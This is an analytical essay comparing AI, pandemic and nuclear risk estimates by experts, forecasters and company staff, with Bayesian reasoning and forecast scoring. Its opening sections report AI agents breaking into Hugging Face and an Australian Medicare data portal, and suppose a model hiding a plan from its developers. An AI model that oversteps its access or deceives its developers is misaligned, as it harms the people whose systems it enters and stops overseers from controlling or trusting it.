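A company usually publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and known faults, when it releases the model. Until then, only staff and a few outside testers know what the card will contain. According to Field and colleagues, OpenAI spent six months on safety research and refinement before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023.

Accidents have taken weeks to months to come out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and people were discussing it publicly before the month ended. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month in an article on four newly disclosed incidents. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn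 of it until September. In November, Information Age quoted the prime minister as calling the breach "completely unacceptable", though he thought the direct effects were minor.

Some facts may stay hidden longer in future. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. A company may never publish a system card for a model it doesn't release. Official testers don't always have access either. Nairobi Law Monthly says the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British government's AI institute.

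GPT-4's release offers a test of whether outsiders' estimates move toward those of company staff once both have seen the same model. In autumn 2022, OpenAI's staff could already use GPT-4, which was far better than any model the public had seen. ESPAI surveyed researchers that summer, before the public knew of GPT-4, and again in October 2023, when anyone could use it. Between the surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, closer to the staff's forecasts, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

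The same two surveys can be used to gauge roughly how much hearing news early would raise someone's estimate of the risk. The mean for extinction or disempowerment barely changed between them, but given sampling error, the true rise could have been as large as 4.7 percentage points, or 0.32 in log-odds, over fourteen months. At that rate, hearing the news six months early would add about 0.14 in log-odds, roughly a tenth of the gap between Bensinger's mean and ESPAI's. This assumes that what companies keep private is about as alarming as what they publish. The calculation would fail if companies withheld their most alarming findings, or if six months of progress in 2026 produced much more news than six months in 2023.

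### How far a disclosure should move an estimate

By Bayes' rule, a new fact multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the fact's probability if a catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if none is. To raise an estimate from 5% to 30%, the fact would have to be 8.1 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

Suppose that something like the Medicare breach had a 90% chance of happening by now in a world headed for an AI catastrophe, and a 60% chance in a world that avoids one. The second number is high because even a world where AI ends up safe would probably go through a period of faulty agents. The ratio is 1.5, so the breach should raise a 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 7.3%, and a 10% estimate to 14.3%. Someone who already assumed such breaches would happen should hardly change their estimate.

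About five independent facts of this strength, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would take someone from 5% to 30%. The 19 cases OpenAI published can't be treated as independent, because they came from one company's agents, mostly within two months, and probably shared many causes. After the first few, each new case adds little, whereas multiplying the odds by 1.5 for all 19 would turn 5% into 99%. A disclosure that would be rare in worlds where AI is safe, such as proof that a model had spent months hiding a plan from its developers, would justify a much larger ratio.

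Private knowledge about the speed of AI progress could also explain only part of the gap. A rough combination of LEAP's scenarios gave a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 10% for the rapid-progress scenario alone. An employee who shared the panel's other views but learned for certain that progress would be rapid should therefore go from 4% to 10%, a rise of 1.0 in log-odds, or about half of the 2.1 gap. To reach Hubinger's figure, the employee would also have to disagree with the panel about what very capable AI would do.

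### Reasons to speak up and to keep quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox, OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms. Because such agreements suppress only criticism, what former staff said in public before then probably understates how worried they were.

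Owning shares gives current staff a reason to keep quiet too, since talk of extinction invites regulation and could scare off investors. Critics see the opposite motive, that warnings of danger promote the product by making it sound powerful. Axios reports that many people read Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or "fear marketing". The more sceptical people Field and colleagues interviewed said that companies answerable to investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. But publicity does not explain either Hubinger's or Coxon's case well, because Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is unlikely to attract shareholders, and Coxon gave up his job.

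Academics also face pressure. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises the idea of runaway self-improvement in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said that academics fear losing funding over it, while company leaders encourage the discussion. If these accounts are right, some of the gap comes from academics keeping their estimates low, and company disclosures would not remove that part.

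Actions a company takes at its own expense are harder to dismiss than its employees' posts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after the Hugging Face break-in, and Fortune reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. Delays are expensive when companies are racing each other, so the managers who ordered them must have found something serious. But a company would also stop work over a security hole or a threatened lawsuit, even if its managers thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand.

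## How each group's short-term forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use the result. But many of the people who made such forecasts also predicted nearer events, such as how AI would do in a mathematics contest, and some of those outcomes are now known. If the people most worried about AI predicted these events more accurately than others did, that would suggest their worry comes from expertise rather than selection, because selection alone should not make them better forecasters.

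One way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave. Suppose Ann gave an event a 20% chance and Bob gave it 5%. If it happened, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Ann by 4 to 1. If it did not, that person should favour Bob by only about 1.2 to 1 (95% against 80%), so surprising outcomes provide most of the evidence.

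### The XPT after three years

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to four AI results. One was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The other three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

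| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the IMO in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they provide little more evidence than a single question would, perhaps 3 or 4 to 1.

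The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect technology in their own field to advance quickly, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

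Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing the most accurate group would have. Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

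The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk. This compares people by their estimates rather than by their label, so the mixed membership of the expert group doesn't affect it. The result doesn't support the idea that either worried or calm people are better forecasters.

The test is also weak, because with at most 169 participants it could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.15. A larger problem is that the people most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 short-term indicators, according to a passage of the tournament report quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. People who give similar answers get similar scores, whatever they think about 2100. The agreement suggests that the two sides expected much the same from the next few years and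 disagreed mainly about what would follow.

### ESPAI's milestones

In the 2023 ESPAI, machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if none chose to. About 250 people answered for each task. The table shows when five of the tasks were forecast to have a 50% chance of being feasible. The dates come from Grace and colleagues, except the one for the novel, which comes from AI Impacts' summary.

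| Task | 50% date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Partly met |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | No clear case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2033 or earlier | Probably met |
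| Write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | About 2030 | No clear case |

The respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a famous mathematical problem, but it solved the mathematical problem first. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs had accepted it. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the famous problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

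A strict judge might not count the Riemann proof, because ESPAI's wording required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even if the proof doesn't count, a forecast of 2050 looks far too late. It would be right only if AI took a long time to get from proving the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance to solving some famous problem alone.

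The respondents' forecast of a 50% chance of a solution by 2050 did not rule out success by 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply roughly a 1 in 13 chance within the first three. The respondents may not have assumed a constant yearly chance, but the calculation suggests that success by 2026 was unlikely on their forecast. This lowers confidence in their sense of what is difficult for AI, but it does not show that their other forecasts are worthless.

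The other two mathematical tasks also seem to be progressing faster than forecast. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's check of predictions for the year, reports that AI agents had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions and that several AI systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 IMO. The answers to open questions show that AI can prove new results, but ESPAI's milestone also required it to choose the theorems. The IMO scores are indirect evidence about the Putnam, a similar but separate contest.

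An earlier set of ESPAI forecasts did better. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that respondents to the 2016 survey had expected nine milestones by early 2023, and that ten had happened. Levermore gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The field's timing on these narrow tasks was about right, since making every forecast 1.5 times later or sooner would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27.

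Scoring such milestones takes judgement. A reader of *Scoring forecasts* wanted to count "explain a game's moves" as met, because ChatGPT had explained its moves in a chess game before it began to make impossible ones. The same reader called the newer forecasts from 2022 "total garbage". Grace and colleagues found that the predicted dates for 15 of 18 tasks were later in subsequent surveys than in 2016, so the good record of the 2016 respondents may not extend to the people surveyed after them.

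### Forecasts from the risk-focused community

No large survey has collected the risk-focused community's forecasts for ESPAI's 39 tasks, so the best evidence comes from individuals who published dated forecasts. In February 2022, Paul Christiano put the chance that AI would be able to win IMO gold by 2025 at less than 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the most pessimistic people in the community, put it at more than 16% (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano, 2022).

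OpenAI's model reached a gold-medal score in July 2025 under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, according to the company's account quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky had given this result about twice the probability that Christiano had, and about seven times the probability that the XPT's superforecasters had, although the superforecasters answered several months later and so had more information. Christiano's estimate was close to the XPT domain experts' 8.6%. All of them thought gold less likely than not.

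Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, according to the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The models that won gold in 2025 all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. A year later, several systems solved every problem. A forecaster can therefore be right that something won't happen by a deadline but still misjudge how soon afterward it will.

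In mid-2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group works on AI safety, forecast the July 2023 scores on two of the tests used in the XPT, MATH and MMLU. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were fairly close to what he expected. His forecasts were easier than the XPT's because they covered a shorter period.

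Members of the community have also expected progress much too early. In 2001 Yudkowsky, then in his early twenties, thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His forecasting record should include this failure as well as his success on the IMO. The IMO forecast may be a better guide to his present judgement, because he had two decades to learn from the earlier error. But the IMO bet was a single question, and the earlier error was about when superhuman AI would arrive, which is much closer to what the extinction estimates are about.

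### From the pace of AI to the risk

A good record of forecasting AI progress is evidence about when very capable AI will arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control such AI or whether losing control would kill them. Carlsmith's breakdown of the risk separates these questions. His first premise is that the relevant kind of AI will be feasible by 2070, which he gave a probability of 65% and the superforecasters gave 80%. If the mathematical results of 2026 raised both figures to 100% and the other probabilities stayed the same, the superforecasters' overall estimate would rise from 1% to 1.25%, and Carlsmith's from 5% to 7.7%. The gap would grow slightly because Carlsmith had given that premise the lower probability.

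Faster progress could also affect those later premises, for example by leaving less time for safety research. A sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project who was surprised by the Riemann proof has reason to expect AI to displace humans sooner. But these sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100, so the proof gives them little reason to change their minds about whether such AI would be lethal.

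A forecaster's record on short-term questions may also be a poor guide to their skill on long-term ones. The superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within about two years, and nobody has tested whether that skill extends to forecasts decades ahead.

### Choosing the forecasts after the fact

Anyone who looks for successful forecasts after the event will find them on both sides. If two equally skilled groups disagree on 20 questions, and each is as likely as the other to be closer to the truth on any of them, each group has a 99.4% chance of being closer on at least five, enough for an impressive list. ESPAI's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis illustrates the problem, since people discuss it because it was so far off. A fair score would cover all 39 tasks, including the dull ones.

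How accurate forecasters appear can also depend on which measure is checked. Participants in a Metaculus forecasting contest underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of publications, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, against a result of 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

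Vague terms also leave room to choose how a forecast is scored. The original definition of the IMO challenge required the AI's developers to release it as open source before the contest, which OpenAI did not do. Yudkowsky had objected to that condition and based his forecast on whether the technical ability existed. Christiano later wrote, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes used the end of 2025 as the deadline and sometimes the contest itself. The July result met both deadlines, but a November result would have met only the later one and started an argument.

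The XPT avoids much of this because its organisers fixed the questions in 2022, and more of them resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

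## Engineered pandemics: biosecurity specialists, virologists and public health researchers

No survey appears to have asked a representative sample of virologists or public health researchers about the chance of human extinction, so nobody can calculate a gap as they can for AI with ESPAI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute ran the closest equivalent, an anonymous international survey of virologists and other infectious disease scientists, but its questions were about the origin of COVID-19 and preparing for later pandemics. In a poll on the same subject, discussed in Biosafety Now's *Specialist Opinion*, nine out of ten experts thought the next pandemic would most likely pass naturally from animals to people, and 8% chose a research accident. Those nine in ten could still include experts who gave a research accident a 30% chance.

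The newest studies don't fill this gap. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) describes a panel of biosecurity experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, some of whom joined because other participants recommended them. A forecasting study from early 2026 included 17 virologists, but its questions were about outbreaks far less severe than an extinction event.

Concern about extinction from disease is mainly limited to a small group. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) uses the term "global catastrophic biological risks" for biological events that could harm the whole species or radically change civilisation. It calls them an emerging concern among "a discrete set of scientists and organizations".

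### The published figures

Most of the available estimates come from that group. One is a range in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on such problems. Williams lists several others, including those of the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

| Source | Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic by 2120 | 3.3% |
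| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 | 2% |
| XPT biorisk experts, 2022 | 7 people | Extinction from any pathogen by 2100 | 1.01% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 77 people | Extinction from any pathogen by 2100 | 0.012% |
| 80,000 Hours | "Some researchers" | Extinction from a biological catastrophe within 100 years | Over 0.01%, perhaps 1% |

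The XPT experts' median was 84 times the superforecasters', but it was based on only seven answers. Fourteen biorisk experts had answered before the tournament, and half did not complete the final survey. With seven answers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median has to run from the lowest answer to the highest.

The experts also can't be treated as a sample of virologists. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students, and the fields that Williams lists for the group, such as health security and technology policy, do not include virology. The organisers warned that the group was probably more worried than the field. Williams adds that it is unclear what a sampling frame for biorisk experts would look like.

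In the XPT, every group of participants, even the biorisk experts and the general existential-risk experts, thought pathogens less likely than either nuclear war or AI to cause extinction. Ord, by contrast, considers engineered pandemics far more dangerous than nuclear war.

The experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for smaller events, such as laboratory escapes and the use of bioweapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected these answers with their overall estimates, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

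The experts did expect engineered pathogens to become more dangerous. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the XPT's answers into yearly risks of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. Between the 2020s and 2030–2050, the experts' estimate of the yearly risk from engineered pathogens nearly doubles, rising by 0.17 percentage points, while their estimate for natural pathogens rises by 0.07 points. Both the experts and the superforecasters expected the engineered risk to fall again after 2050.

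### A dispute about laboratory accidents

The professions' numerical estimates differ most sharply for a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two other kinds of virus more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Inglesby, who worked at a health security centre, supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014).

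Their calculation begins with reports of four accidental infections in high-containment American laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so the expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The 2 million seems to be a slip. Their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits the 2,000 expected deaths.)

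Ron Fouchier, a Rotterdam virologist who runs such experiments, recalculated the risk for his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He concluded that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. For a laboratory with ten staff, his figure is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table breaks that factor into its parts.

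| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, and counts by worker instead of by laboratory | 14 | The same accident reports, which include no viral infections |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 3 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | Studies of flu patients and their contacts |
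| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing clinical studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact or none, instead of about 100 |
| The virus spreads less well between people | 2 | Assumption |

The accident data explain only a small part of the disagreement. The two factors of 100 and the factor of 10 together lower the risk 100,000-fold, and Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how much effect individual safety measures had.

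Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of 10 and the factor for quarantine arbitrary. They thought vaccination and drugs would reduce the virus a worker sheds by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. They also accused Fouchier of counting vaccines and drugs twice, because many of the workers in the original accident data already had them. If Fouchier accepted only the last two points, his figure would still be about 220,000 times lower than theirs.

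The absence of viral infections also doesn't show that the rate is close to zero. When no event occurs in *N* years of observation, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is 0.15%, only slightly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. They added that viruses had infected workers in high-containment laboratories in several other countries.

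A deeper problem is that Fouchier multiplied the safeguards as if each would fail independently. Antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. On Fouchier's numbers, the two measures would reduce the risk 500-fold if staff noticed every exposure, but only about tenfold if they missed one in ten. Fouchier argued that alarms and inspections make an unnoticed exposure unlikely, while Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review in which most laboratory infections had no identified cause. They also described three recent American accidents in which staff sent dangerous material they believed was safe out of a secure laboratory, so the source laboratory's precautions could not protect the recipients.

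Both sides also argued from history. In 2014 Fouchier said that scientific research had never triggered a virus pandemic. His critics replied in CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) that this is hard to reconcile with evidence about an H1N1 flu strain. Fouchier later wrote that nobody knows what caused the 1977 flu epidemic, and that laboratories took few precautions then.

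Klotz (2015) considered the whole field rather than one laboratory, and calculated that 30 laboratories, all as careful as Fouchier's, would have a 3 in 100,000 chance of an accident that leads to a pandemic. If that pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll would still be about 4,000 deaths, and Klotz thought it highly unlikely that every laboratory would be so careful. Fouchier (2015) replied in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk"* that Klotz had not justified any other way of adjusting for safety measures, which he called the key challenge in the debate.

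The US government hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks independently. Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research, across the whole United States, at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). Lipsitch and Inglesby counted 18 government-funded projects that might fall under the pause. If each represents one laboratory, their method gives 0.2% to 2% a year, roughly 20 to 90 times Gryphon's range. If all 18 were as safe as Fouchier says his laboratory is, the risk would be more than 400,000 times lower than Gryphon's. On this rough comparison, Gryphon's estimate is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's, though Fouchier could be right that his own laboratory is unusually safe. Two of Gryphon's staff later called for basic research on how laboratory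 accidents happen, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017).

### What virologists have said about regulation

Virologists disagree about these experiments. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes letters to *Science* and *Nature* in which 22 virologists announced their interest in extending the work to another strain of bird flu. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute, took the opposite side after flu researchers ended a voluntary one-year pause. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes his demand that governments, funders and regulators "urgently address the risks". He objected that the flu researchers themselves had started the move to end the pause.

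In *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research*, a task force convened by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists proposed conditions on research with pandemic risks instead of a ban. It recommended that such research be very likely to benefit public health, and that scientists use safer substitutes where they can.

Views on regulation can't be converted into probabilities. A virologist may oppose a ban because the risk seems negligible, or because the research seems likely to prevent more deaths than it causes. Fouchier made both arguments. He noted that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century, and thought the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory.

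### Bioweapons and epidemics made easier by AI

Security specialists have more often estimated the chance of an attack. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) used a Delphi study to ask 59 American experts about a large-scale biological attack within ten years. The experts came from fields including biology, public health, veterinary medicine and counterterrorism, and answered anonymously in two rounds. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), a presentation in Geneva, reported as its main result that the experts disagreed widely. But they thought terrorists and other non-state attackers significantly more likely than governments to use biological weapons. Fifty-one of the 59 said there should be a "red line" for research on biological threats, but few of them defined it.

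Earlier forecasts by security specialists look too high. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a 2005 survey, run by the American senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a biological attack within a decade at 32.6% on average. No large attack followed. This one result doesn't discredit the experts, because their average forecast implied a 67.4% chance of no attack, and a forecast of 95% would have been only 1.4 times better supported by the outcome. In 2008 a US commission went further and predicted that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* points out that the commission's report arguably did not substantiate that prediction.

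The most detailed recent estimates concern epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of these experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 17% in laboratory biology alone. They were a broader group than the XPT's biorisk experts, but only about 3% of the roughly 1,500 people invited took part, perhaps because the institute told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work.

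The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Based on the experts' answers, the risk for 2028 should now be about five times their baseline.

However, a later group of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists gave the same median for 2028, 0.3%, although their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). These were different people from the first group, so nobody can tell whether the first group would have raised its estimate as predicted.

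The same forecasters predicted the results of an experiment in which 153 novices attempted basic laboratory work, some with AI and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the three main tasks, against 7% of the others. The virologists had predicted 40% with AI and 30% without, and the superforecasters 16% and 8%. Virologists therefore don't always give the lower estimates, and they greatly overestimated what these novices could do. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median forecast for an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

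The risk-focused community's estimates for epidemics of this size aren't obviously higher than anyone else's. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI made such attacks much easier. These figures are close to the 0.3% and 1.5% from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose estimates also covered accidents and attacks by groups.

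### From an epidemic to extinction

The main disagreement is therefore about how often an epidemic would become an existential catastrophe. At 0.3% a year, a century would have an average of 0.3 human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. For Ord's 3.3% to be right, about one in nine of these epidemics would have to destroy humanity's future. If AI raised the yearly chance to 1.5%, about one in 45 would still have to do so. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one in 10,000 for pandemics that begin in research laboratories, though they called this figure "somewhat arbitrary".

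In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that engineered pandemics are a serious danger but thinks Ord offers far too little evidence for a figure as high as 1 in 30. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to be extremely deadly and contagious, get past public health measures and reach isolated populations. Someone able to make it would also have to be willing to kill everyone. Thorstad argues that showing each step is possible does not show that the whole sequence has a 1 in 30 chance.

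Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who both worked on existential risk at FHI, recognise many of the same obstacles. They mention a rat on Christmas Island as one mammal species known to have died out from disease. Their models, based on past terrorism, wars and laboratory accidents, give a combined extinction risk of at most about 0.03% per century, less than a hundredth of Ord's figure. They still consider it worth spending money to reduce the risk, because extinction would also prevent all future lives.

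One reply to Thorstad is that history is a poor guide when technology is changing. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their models leave out the main source of future risk, the possibility that many more people will be able to build advanced weapons. That omission is a good reason to estimate the risk at more than 0.03%, but it doesn't show that the risk is 100 times higher. They also give examples of groups that wanted to kill all or most of humanity, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, though none has had the means.

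Ord's defenders can also reply that his figure covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, and a pandemic could cause such a collapse without reaching every island. This weakens the argument from isolated populations, but they need evidence that the survivors would not rebuild.

Some people in biosecurity also say that they can't publish their strongest reasons because the details could help an attacker. For this reason, the XPT's organisers kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked for numbers without written explanations. The precaution was sensible, but it left outsiders unable to examine why the experts' median was so much higher than the superforecasters'. Thorstad's case against 3.3% is strong on the public evidence, but it does not establish how low the true figure is.

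### Interests and secrets

Both sides of the laboratory dispute had professional interests in it. Fouchier declared that he worked on the disputed experiments, received American and European funding for them and held a related patent. A ban would have ended part of his work. Biosecurity centres attract more money when governments and donors are worried about pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to run the risk assessment. Gryphon's result was closer to their estimate than to Fouchier's, which suggests that professional interest may have affected his assumptions more than theirs. Such interest can't explain much of the difference over extinction, because Ord and Thorstad are both philosophers with no laboratory work at stake.

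Secret information is a more plausible explanation in biology than in many other fields. The Soviet Union kept a bioweapons programme going until 1992, two decades after it signed the treaty banning such weapons, and most virologists could not have known its extent. Today, specialists with access to intelligence may know about programmes or plots that others don't. But Boddie told the Geneva meeting that intelligence on the subject was limited, and many of the reasons specialists give for worrying are public. For example, a workshop summary by CGSR (2026), a security research centre at the Livermore laboratory in California, reports that many experts think America is more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. It mentions the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization, falling trust in public health and advances in AI.

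## Nuclear war: security specialists and existential-risk researchers

Researchers have asked security specialists for probabilities of nuclear war since at least 1988, so there is more to compare here than in biology. But they asked about very different events. A single bomb dropped on a warship would count as nuclear use and might kill a few hundred people, while a war that destroyed dozens of cities could kill tens of millions. Humanity would go extinct only if something also killed the survivors, most likely a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world.

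### What security specialists have estimated

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), which also covered biological attacks, the American senator Richard Lugar sent 132 questionnaires to experts whose opinions he valued and got 85 back. He asked for the chance of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", which includes nuclear use of any size. Most respondents (79%) thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack, so their estimates are weak evidence about the chance of war between states.

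Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey about a major war, published as *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. They recruited specialists by advertising through professional networks, searching the staff pages of relevant organisations, and asking each contact to nominate two people who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would disagree. Participants needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The team emailed 514 specialists directly, and 110 people completed the first questionnaire.

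The table also includes two smaller surveys that Williams and colleagues describe, one by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and one by the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank. The last column shows each risk spread evenly over its period.

| Survey | Specialists | Outcome | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | 11 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
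| Lugar, 2005 | 79 | Nuclear attack anywhere within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | 50 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
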